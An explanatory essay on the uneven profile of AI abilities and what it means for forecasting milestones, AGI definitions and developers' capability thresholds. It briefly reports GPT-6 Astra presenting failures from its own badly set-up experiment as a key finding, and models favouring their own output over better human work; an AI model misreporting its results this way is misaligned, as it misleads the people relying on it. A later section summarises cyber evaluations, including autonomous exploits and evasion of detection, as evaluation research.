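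The chess range is much wider than the ImageNet one. It runs from a beginner to a world champion, whereas the two people who set the ImageNet levels differed mainly in how much they had practised. Part of the contrast between 49 years for chess and three for ImageNet therefore comes from the choice of baselines.

When AI takes a long time to progress from the bottom of the human range to the top, several skills can be within that range at once. Chess and Go programs were both within it for about two decades. But even if the range runs all the way from beginner to champion, chess programs had passed the top of it before photograph-sorting programs reached the bottom, so all three skills were never within it in the same year. Each program was built for only one job, so the example shows how the field developed but doesn't show that a single general system must develop the same way.

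Some recent crossings have been much faster. Models went from scoring almost zero on the games of ARC-AGI-3 to matching the human baseline in about six months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report similar progress on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires long chains of decisions. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

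Models are taking longer to match the best human players. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra wins 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for the best people. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models may have learned about it from the web. But Astra also wins 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, which came out in 2026, so prior knowledge doesn't explain all of its success. The best people win about 95% of runs at that difficulty, which shows that a model can still be well short of them soon after it becomes competent.

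### Uneven help for consultants

Most jobs lack the fixed rules and clear results of games, and a worker who uses AI has to find out where it can be trusted. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, including Ethan Mollick, tested this with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On a task the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't.

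The tasks looked about equally hard, so the consultants couldn't easily tell which ones to do themselves. Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for this uneven boundary. Their experiment used GPT-4, which is now far behind the leading models, so the results are weak evidence of where the boundary lies today.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a reason why AI often seems less reliable to its users than its average scores suggest. Imagine a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans sag dangerously. The average span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average length of the span under their feet is

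0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

The supports stand for things the model knows, and the spans for the gaps it has to fill by guessing. A user with a randomly chosen problem is more likely to land in a large gap than a small one because it covers more ground. If the supports are placed at random, the gap the user lands in is on average twice as long as the mean gap.

Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the long ones. In this model, general improvement makes a system more reliable but leaves it just as uneven. Developers can do better if they know where the long spans are and put new supports there. They would also get the right average from a test that sampled problems the way users do, so Gans's argument applies only to tests that give small gaps too much weight.

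### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has since tested AI on whole pieces of work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

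*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for human work. Meeting 100% would mean that it was fine to automate the task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs could not return one. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples to work from when it designed a graphic in Epoch AI's style, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read. Epoch AI's own designer made a clean, simple chart.

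In November, Hong reported results for six newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. The two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Models with nearly the same score on the index can therefore differ considerably in how useful their work is.

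Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people.

A model can average 82% and still complete no tasks, because each task has many requirements. Suppose a task has 20 and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. To succeed half the time, it would need a chance of almost 97% on each. Real requirements are not independent, and some are harder than others, but the example shows how a fairly modest rise in a model's average could take it from almost never completing a task to often completing it.

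Epoch AI's standard may be a little harsh. Employees get comments on their drafts, but the models in the October round got none. Hong and colleagues also say that a person's work of the same quality would be "rejected or revised", which are different outcomes. But feedback doesn't always help enough. In February, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on its article over two rounds and still thought it would be easier to start again.

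An employee should also learn from such comments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. A model that needs the same corrections every week is less useful than its first draft suggests.

AI has done somewhat better on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, video and web apps. In one test, human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the test came out, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to this standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, and newer models may well do better. This is consistent with Epoch AI's result, because a system with a 15.8% chance of success at each of 11 tasks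 would fail all of them about 15% of the time.

### From simple errors to taste

The weaknesses of language models used to be easier to describe. In Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*, the interviewer points out that models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad shortly before OpenAI could say that ChatGPT correctly counted the letter r in "strawberry". In his review of Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick writes that the unevenness in models' abilities is no longer about simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to pin down.

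Mollick gave Fable several difficult jobs in unrelated areas. One was to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. Fable worked out how to use the keyboard's lights, knob and joystick by studying its software, then wrote six games that worked on the first try.

Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about parks and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his business students had produced the plan, but he stopped before Fable could try to run the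 business. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

Fable's weaknesses showed most clearly when it had to recreate a famously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, in a form that would be fun to use. It built a website covering all 35 major works on the reading list, with notes drawn from Auden's own scholarship. Mollick found no major errors and thought the site would have taken people months to build. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable also gave confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without checking what Auden had said about those features. It could fix each problem in minutes, but Mollick had to point out every one.

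These are one expert's impressions of jobs he chose himself, and nobody did the same jobs for comparison. Mollick also wonders whether his instructions were partly to blame. His conclusion is convincing for work with text and code, where Epoch AI independently found a similar weakness in judging finished work. It is too optimistic for AI as a whole, because models still make simple errors about everyday images. The experiment with too little room for answers also failed because of a basic set-up mistake, which Astra then didn't recognise.

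In April 2025, Mollick called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He considered them superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but too unreliable to use without human expertise. Fable 5.2 is far more capable than either, but the description still fits.

### Finished tasks and unfinished jobs

This record gives some support to the view that AI can have large effects without ever having a human-like profile. A system that misreads street scenes can still prove an important theorem. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". In one of his examples, Fable used videos, photographs and catalogues to place about 5,000 identifiable books in a 3D reconstruction of the writer Umberto Eco's library.

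The same record also supports people who think the weaknesses matter, because the models still needed guidance. Someone had to tell Fable that its literature course was dull, and someone would have to catch Astra's false finding before publication. As long as a person is needed for this, AI can make the job much faster but can't do it alone. Ho notes that by early 2026 models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, while their effects on the economy were still small.

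Which of these matters more depends largely on whether people can separate the part that AI does well from the rest of the job. Mathematics is unusually easy to divide, because a computer can check a finished proof and the prover doesn't need good taste to know it is right. In a smaller example from Epoch AI's own office, Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Deciding what a chart should show, or whether an experiment has gone wrong, is much harder to separate from the rest of a researcher's work.

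A single weakness can therefore hold back a whole line of work. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term *reverse salient* for the one problem that stops an entire system from advancing. When developers solve it, many tasks may become possible at once, so AI's ability to do whole jobs could jump suddenly after slow progress. Some of these obstacles lie outside AI. Even if a model designed drugs perfectly, they would still have to go through clinical trials.

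Removing one obstacle can also reveal another. Ho's example is Epoch AI's podcast, where staff have mostly prepared questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions than they did, the difficult part would become listening to the guest and asking good follow-ups. He thinks such shifts can continue for a surprisingly long time, partly because people often don't know a job requires a skill until they try to do it without that skill.

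## What uneven abilities do to forecasts of milestones

A *milestone* is a defined achievement whose date forecasters try to predict, such as AI doing a whole job without help. A milestone that requires every skill on a list falls on the latest crossing time, while one that requires only one of them, no matter which, falls on the earliest. On the list of eight skills from chess to freelance projects, AI reached the human baseline for the first skill in 1997 and still hasn't reached it for all eight. Two people could agree on every date in that list and still differ by at least 29 years on when AI "reached human level".

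Forecasters don't know future crossing times, so they have to work with probabilities. Suppose each of ten skills has a 90% chance of reaching the human baseline by some year. If the skills are independent, the chance that all ten have reached it is

0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

If they move together, so that either all ten arrive by then or none does, the chance is 90%. Now take an earlier year, by which each skill has only a 10% chance. The chance that at least one has arrived is

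1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

if the skills are independent, but only 10% if they move together.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. By the later year, each skill has a 99% chance if progress is fast and an 81% chance if it is slow, and nothing else connects the skills. Each still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now

(0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰) / 2 = 51%.

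| Link between the skills | All ten, if each has a 90% chance | At least one, if each has a 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 65% |
| Shared fast or slow progress | 51% | 49% |
| They move together | 90% | 10% |

The link between skills in the middle row is weak. Learning that one skill has missed the later date raises the chance that another will miss it from 10% to 18%. Even so, this link raises the chance that all ten arrive by that date from about a third to about a half.

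Skills can also hold one another back. If developers always left exactly one of the ten unfinished, with each equally likely to be the one, each skill would still have a 90% chance of being finished, but the chance of finishing all ten would be zero. Severe trade-offs of the kind Kevin Kelly expects would push that chance toward zero.

If a forecaster treats the skills as independent, the forecast depends on how finely the skills are divided. Splitting the ten skills into twenty, each with a 90% chance, would lower the chance of achieving all of them from 35% to 12%, although nothing about AI would have changed. If one skill were split into algebra and geometry, for example, the two would almost certainly arrive at about the same time. A long list of requirements is therefore a good reason to expect a late date only if many of them could fail separately.

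### What links the dates

The strong correlations between benchmarks are some evidence that crossing times are linked, but they only show that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A forecaster needs to know whether a delay in one skill makes a delay in another more likely. That depends on the cause of the delay. A shortage of chips or money would delay nearly everything, while a lack of data about touch would delay housework but not mathematics.

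AI could master two perfectly linked skills at different times. If it always mastered the second exactly ten years after the first, a milestone that requires both skills would still come ten years after a milestone that either skill alone would meet.

Uncertainty about when AI will acquire each skill widens the expected gap between the first and the last. Suppose the date for each of ten skills is normally distributed, with a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of five years. If the dates are independent, the earliest will on average be about 2027 and the latest about 2043. If half the variance comes from causes that affect all ten skills equally, the averages are about 2030 and 2040. A forecaster with no idea which skill will come last should still expect the last one to come well after 2035.

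### "Every task" and "every occupation"

Survey answers don't always follow this logic. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast put the chance of each milestone at 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
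| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for machines doing every task should therefore be the same as or later than the date for every occupation, but in all three surveys it was much earlier. Differences in when machines reach human level on each task cannot explain this.

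AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap, but the two sets of questions differed in more than the definition. Before estimating when every occupation could be automated, respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thought of one that would be among the last. This probably made them focus on the occupation that would take longest. "Every task" may instead have made people imagine a single machine that could do everything. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong.

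Whatever the cause, changing the wording moved the forecast date by at least 69 years, while seven years of AI progress between the first and last surveys moved the date for every task by 14 years.

### One panel's date for AGI

A more recent survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a much more detailed definition. It reports the answers of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in April and May 2026. The definition requires a commercially available AI system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform". The reference year for human performance is 2025, and running the system must cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

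The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median estimate of the chance of that happening was 80% in both groups. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

If we treat the experts' medians as one person's views, the unconditional median is later than the conditional one. A 50% chance overall corresponds to a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which falls halfway between 2050 and 2065, in the late 2050s. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore give a date several years too early. The question also asks when a majority of the panel will agree, which may be some time after the system appears.

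Under the definition, AI can fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but it can't leave out an entire occupation. Allowing some failures makes a milestone much more likely to be met. For example, if AI has a 90% chance of having each of ten independent skills, the chance that it has at least nine is 74%, compared with 35% for all ten. The allowance helps less if one weakness, such as poor judgement of finished work, affects more than a tenth of the tasks in even one occupation.

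A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition has a higher human baseline but no cost condition, and a system could meet it while being useless in a few small occupations. It isn't obvious which definition AI would meet first.

### Time horizons in software

A milestone tied to a single skill avoids much of this difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concentrates on software and related technical tasks, partly because AI that does them well could speed up AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the model's chance of success is

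p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. If the trend continued, a model would reach that horizon in 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

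The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both dates are about two decades before their forecasts for AGI, which would outperform professionals in every office job.

The panel probably underestimated progress in programming. Its members expected the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. For recent models, the 80% horizon has been about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly 5.4 hours. At the current rate, the 80% horizon would pass eight hours in early 2027.

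### How solid the trend is

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even that is a fairly small problem for a forecaster, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of growth.

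The choice of tasks has affected the rate more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR revised its task set in January 2026. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a good reason not to read too much into the early part of the trend, but today's models are far beyond that range.

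The choice of human baseline can push the date even later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that the people METR tests have never seen the software. An employee who knew it well might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. Measured against that employee, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to 2.7 hours, and AI would need about 3.3 doublings, or a year, to make up the difference. A company deciding whether to replace its own staff should use this later date.

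Wiblin also describes METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds at about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts can help with the middle third, but someone else has to do the tasks the model always fails.

### From software to other skills

A trend in one skill is little help in predicting when another will reach a milestone unless we know how far apart the two skills are. PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months* summarises an earlier METR comparison across domains. Time horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes for software and reasoning, and were much shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. But they were growing at similar rates, doubling every four to seven months. If one skill's horizon is 50 times another's and both double every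 five months, the second skill will reach each milestone about 28 months after the first.

This calculation works only if both skills are improving at the same rate and a time horizon makes sense for both. It is much harder to apply to judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have automatic checks for code but not for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

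AI performance on real work may lag behind performance on tests, even in research at AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from OpenAI's and Google's own work with the horizons METR's trend implies for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, performance on real work would be only 18 months behind. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. The comparison is indirect because Naam estimates the models' METR horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

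### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone that depends on programming but concerns a whole job. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone, the *automated coder*, as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

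Even this milestone requires more than one skill, and the forecasters disagree about how long a task AI would have to complete to meet it. In a discussion of the update at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland explained that Kokotajlo requires an 80% horizon of one year, while Lifland requires 125 years. A large software project can take that much work because it can involve hundreds of people at once. Using Lifland's figure moves Kokotajlo's forecast from October 2028 to December 2029, if both forecasts use the same doubling time. Going from one year to 125 takes about seven doublings, or 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The forecast moves by only 14 months because progress can speed up in their model.

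A commenter objected that the milestone is ambiguous. No company faces this choice, and either option could put it out of business. There is also a wide range between a company that would barely survive without its human engineers and one that has already let them go because they weren't worth their salaries. Unless AI crosses that range quickly, it isn't clear which point in it counts as the milestone. The group accepted these weaknesses but replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another commenter suggested watching when a company's spending on AI approaches its spending on engineers' salaries. This would be easier to measure, but it would also depend on the price of AI.

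By November the group was focusing on a later milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would choose a staff of only AI researchers over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Programming is part of that work, so the automated coder should presumably arrive by then too.

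The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

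A superhuman AI researcher doesn't have to beat people at every part of research. A group of AI systems with mediocre judgement could still outdo the best human team if it ran enough experiments. This milestone therefore falls somewhere between the earliest and latest crossing times, depending on how much strengths in some parts of research can make up for weaknesses in others.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a date more than twenty years later for a similarly broad milestone. Differences in wording can't explain most of that disagreement. The experts answered in the spring, before METR's estimate, but the two groups also seem to disagree about how crossing times are linked. If AI takes over AI research, one early crossing could bring forward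 the others, as in the argument about self-improving AI. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations is evidence against a very short gap between crossings, because designing evaluations is part of AI research.

### Whether AGI arrived in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

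Many experts disagreed with OpenAI's claim that the AGI era had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh says he is very confident that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, since Astra got almost half of the questions about everyday images and clips wrong. Brockman had instead emphasised how fast Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. The two could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Walsh requires AGI to match all human cognitive abilities.

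Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation, objected to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. She argued that what counts as "economically valuable work" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She concluded that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

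Other definitions give very different dates. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. For AI researcher Joscha Bach, AGI would have to learn well from far less text than today's models need. METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions, includes some based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy.

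The term still has meaning despite these disagreements, because a concept can be clear from a distance and vague close up. A driver 300 kilometres from Paris can say roughly how far away it is. In the suburbs, the driver can't give an exact distance, because people don't agree on where Paris begins.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, while the expert panel's median date is 2050. The 27-year gap between these definitions matters far more now than it did in 1950. The dates were then 73 and 100 years away, so a forecast of "about 85 years" would have been reasonably accurate for both. In 2026, one date is three years in the past and the other is 24 years in the future.

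People still agree about extreme cases. Nobody thinks a pocket calculator is AGI, and almost everyone would accept a system that was better than all people at everything. But to give a date, a forecaster has to choose one of the definitions. The dispute also results from uneven abilities. If all skills had reached the human level in the same year, Astra would have met most of the ability-based definitions together, and Walsh and Brockman would have had much less to argue about.

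### Forecasting the skills separately

A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by giving dates for individual skills before giving one for AGI. Which skills matter depends on the forecast's purpose. Someone worried about cyberattacks needs the date for hacking, and a developer's capability threshold may also be based on that skill. A researcher studying unemployment needs to know when AI will acquire the last of the skills a job requires. For most office jobs, that last skill is more likely to be judging finished work or learning from experience than writing code.

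Each forecast date also needs a human baseline, a required success rate and a limit on cost. "AI can do a day's programming" could mean succeeding half the time on work that takes a newcomer eight hours, or 95% of the time on work that takes an experienced employee eight hours. At current rates of progress, using the experienced employee as the baseline instead of the newcomer could by itself delay the date by about a year.

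Estimating the links is harder, but a forecaster can start by asking how a delay in one skill would change the forecast for another. Suppose AI still couldn't judge its own research in 2030. If the forecaster would then push back the date for learning from experience by several years, they think the two skills share an obstacle, and shouldn't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. If they wouldn't change the date at all, they should multiply the probabilities and expect any milestone requiring both skills to come later. The forecaster should also ask how progress in one skill would change the forecast for others, since Lifland and colleagues expect success in AI research to bring forward almost everything else.

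Separate forecasts are also easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel learned within weeks that its estimate of software horizons was probably too low, but it may have to wait decades to learn whether its AGI forecast was right. If the panelists had also forecast how closely other skills would follow software, they could have used that early result to work out how much to change their AGI date.

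## Safety and progress tests that use human-level thresholds

Before each release, an AI developer has to decide whether a model needs stronger protections. Developers base that decision on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger a response, such as added safeguards, when tests show that a model has reached them. Many of these thresholds refer to people, and they can be a poor fit for a model with a combination of abilities that people don't have.

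### What the companies compare AI with

The main thresholds are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The thresholds that compare AI with people most directly are about AI research, because AI that did this work well could speed up the development of every other AI ability.

| Developer | Threshold | What reaching it triggers |
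| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |
| Google DeepMind | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI | Exceptional security against theft, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
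| OpenAI (High) | AI is as useful as giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI (Critical) | AI is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's threshold applies only if the AI costs at most five times as much as the staff, and Google DeepMind's applies only if the costs are roughly comparable.

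The word "any" in Google DeepMind's threshold is ambiguous. AI could automate one team's work years before it could automate every team's.

All three companies also have thresholds based on the speed of progress. Anthropic's applies if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In its example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 9², or 81. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which suggests that the company may be at or near this threshold even though its models can't yet replace its researchers. However, METR may have used a different baseline.

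Thresholds based on whole jobs have been hard to apply. In 2025 Anthropic introduced one for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic's current policy has no entry-level threshold.

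Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are based on comparing what people can do with and without AI. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "novice" actors meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold concerns help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. Reaching either threshold triggers protections against misuse, which at Anthropic include filters on dangerous requests. Anthropic has another threshold for AI that can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons. It thinks perhaps a few hundred people have that expertise.

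OpenAI's definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its framework, but OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

### One skill reaches a threshold alone

A single model's ratings can differ widely between domains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity.

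A model meets the Critical definition for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to a human hacker's skill.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official release. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

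The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its published examples include only a few such systems, so the Critical rating seems partly precautionary. This caution is reasonable because missing a threshold could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

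Astra's performance was uneven even within cybersecurity. In Irregular's smaller exercises, it averaged a 100% success rate at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but 52% at avoiding detection. It fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, but this was below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High self-improvement capability.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. A threshold that required human-level performance on every skill would have triggered none of these measures, because Astra still misjudges everyday scenes that most adults understand.

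### How one threshold can fail in both directions

Here is an invented AI system, with its skills measured in standard deviations above or below a typical AI researcher.

| Skill | Level |
| --- | --- |
| Writing code | +4 |
| Running experiments | +2 |
| Choosing what to test | −1 |
| Judging results | −2 |

This system fails a test of whether it can replace a researcher because of the last two skills. But it could still speed up a project that takes a researcher 100 hours, 80 of them spent on coding and experiments. If the system does that part in 8 hours and the researcher does the rest, the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Progress in AI might speed up by much less, since researchers also need computing power. Still, a company that used only the replacement test would record a failure even though its research was speeding up.

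OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement partly allows for this. A model also reaches the threshold if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and the superhuman research scientist a leading one. With a system like the one in the table, that order could be reversed, because research could speed up greatly before the system was a superhuman scientist. The speed-up would then have to last several months before it counted.

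A test of coding alone has the opposite problem. The system passes easily, and people may assume it can also judge results, because a human who coded that well would probably be a competent researcher. A company might then let the system decide which findings to trust.

For example, suppose 10 of 100 research ideas work. A researcher who judges 95% of both the good and the bad ideas correctly accepts 9.5 good ones and 4.5 bad ones on average, so about two thirds of the accepted ideas are good. A system that judges 80% of each correctly accepts 8 good ones and 18 bad ones, so fewer than a third are good. If the system tested ten times as many ideas, it would accept about 80 good ones, but also about 180 bad ones.

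OpenAI's five self-improvement evaluations cover debugging, making code faster, training models and data-science competitions. Some require a model to choose its own methods, but they mostly reward results that can be checked against a known answer or a score. They are therefore better evidence about the first two skills in the table than about the last two.

### Tracking the floor and the peaks

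A progress scale can hide the same unevenness. In 2023 Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called *Levels of AGI*, which rates AI by performance and generality. The grid has one column for narrow systems, which do a single task or a small set of tasks, and another for general systems. Its rows are five levels of performance above a bottom row for software with no AI.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example in 2023 |
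| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Smart speakers |
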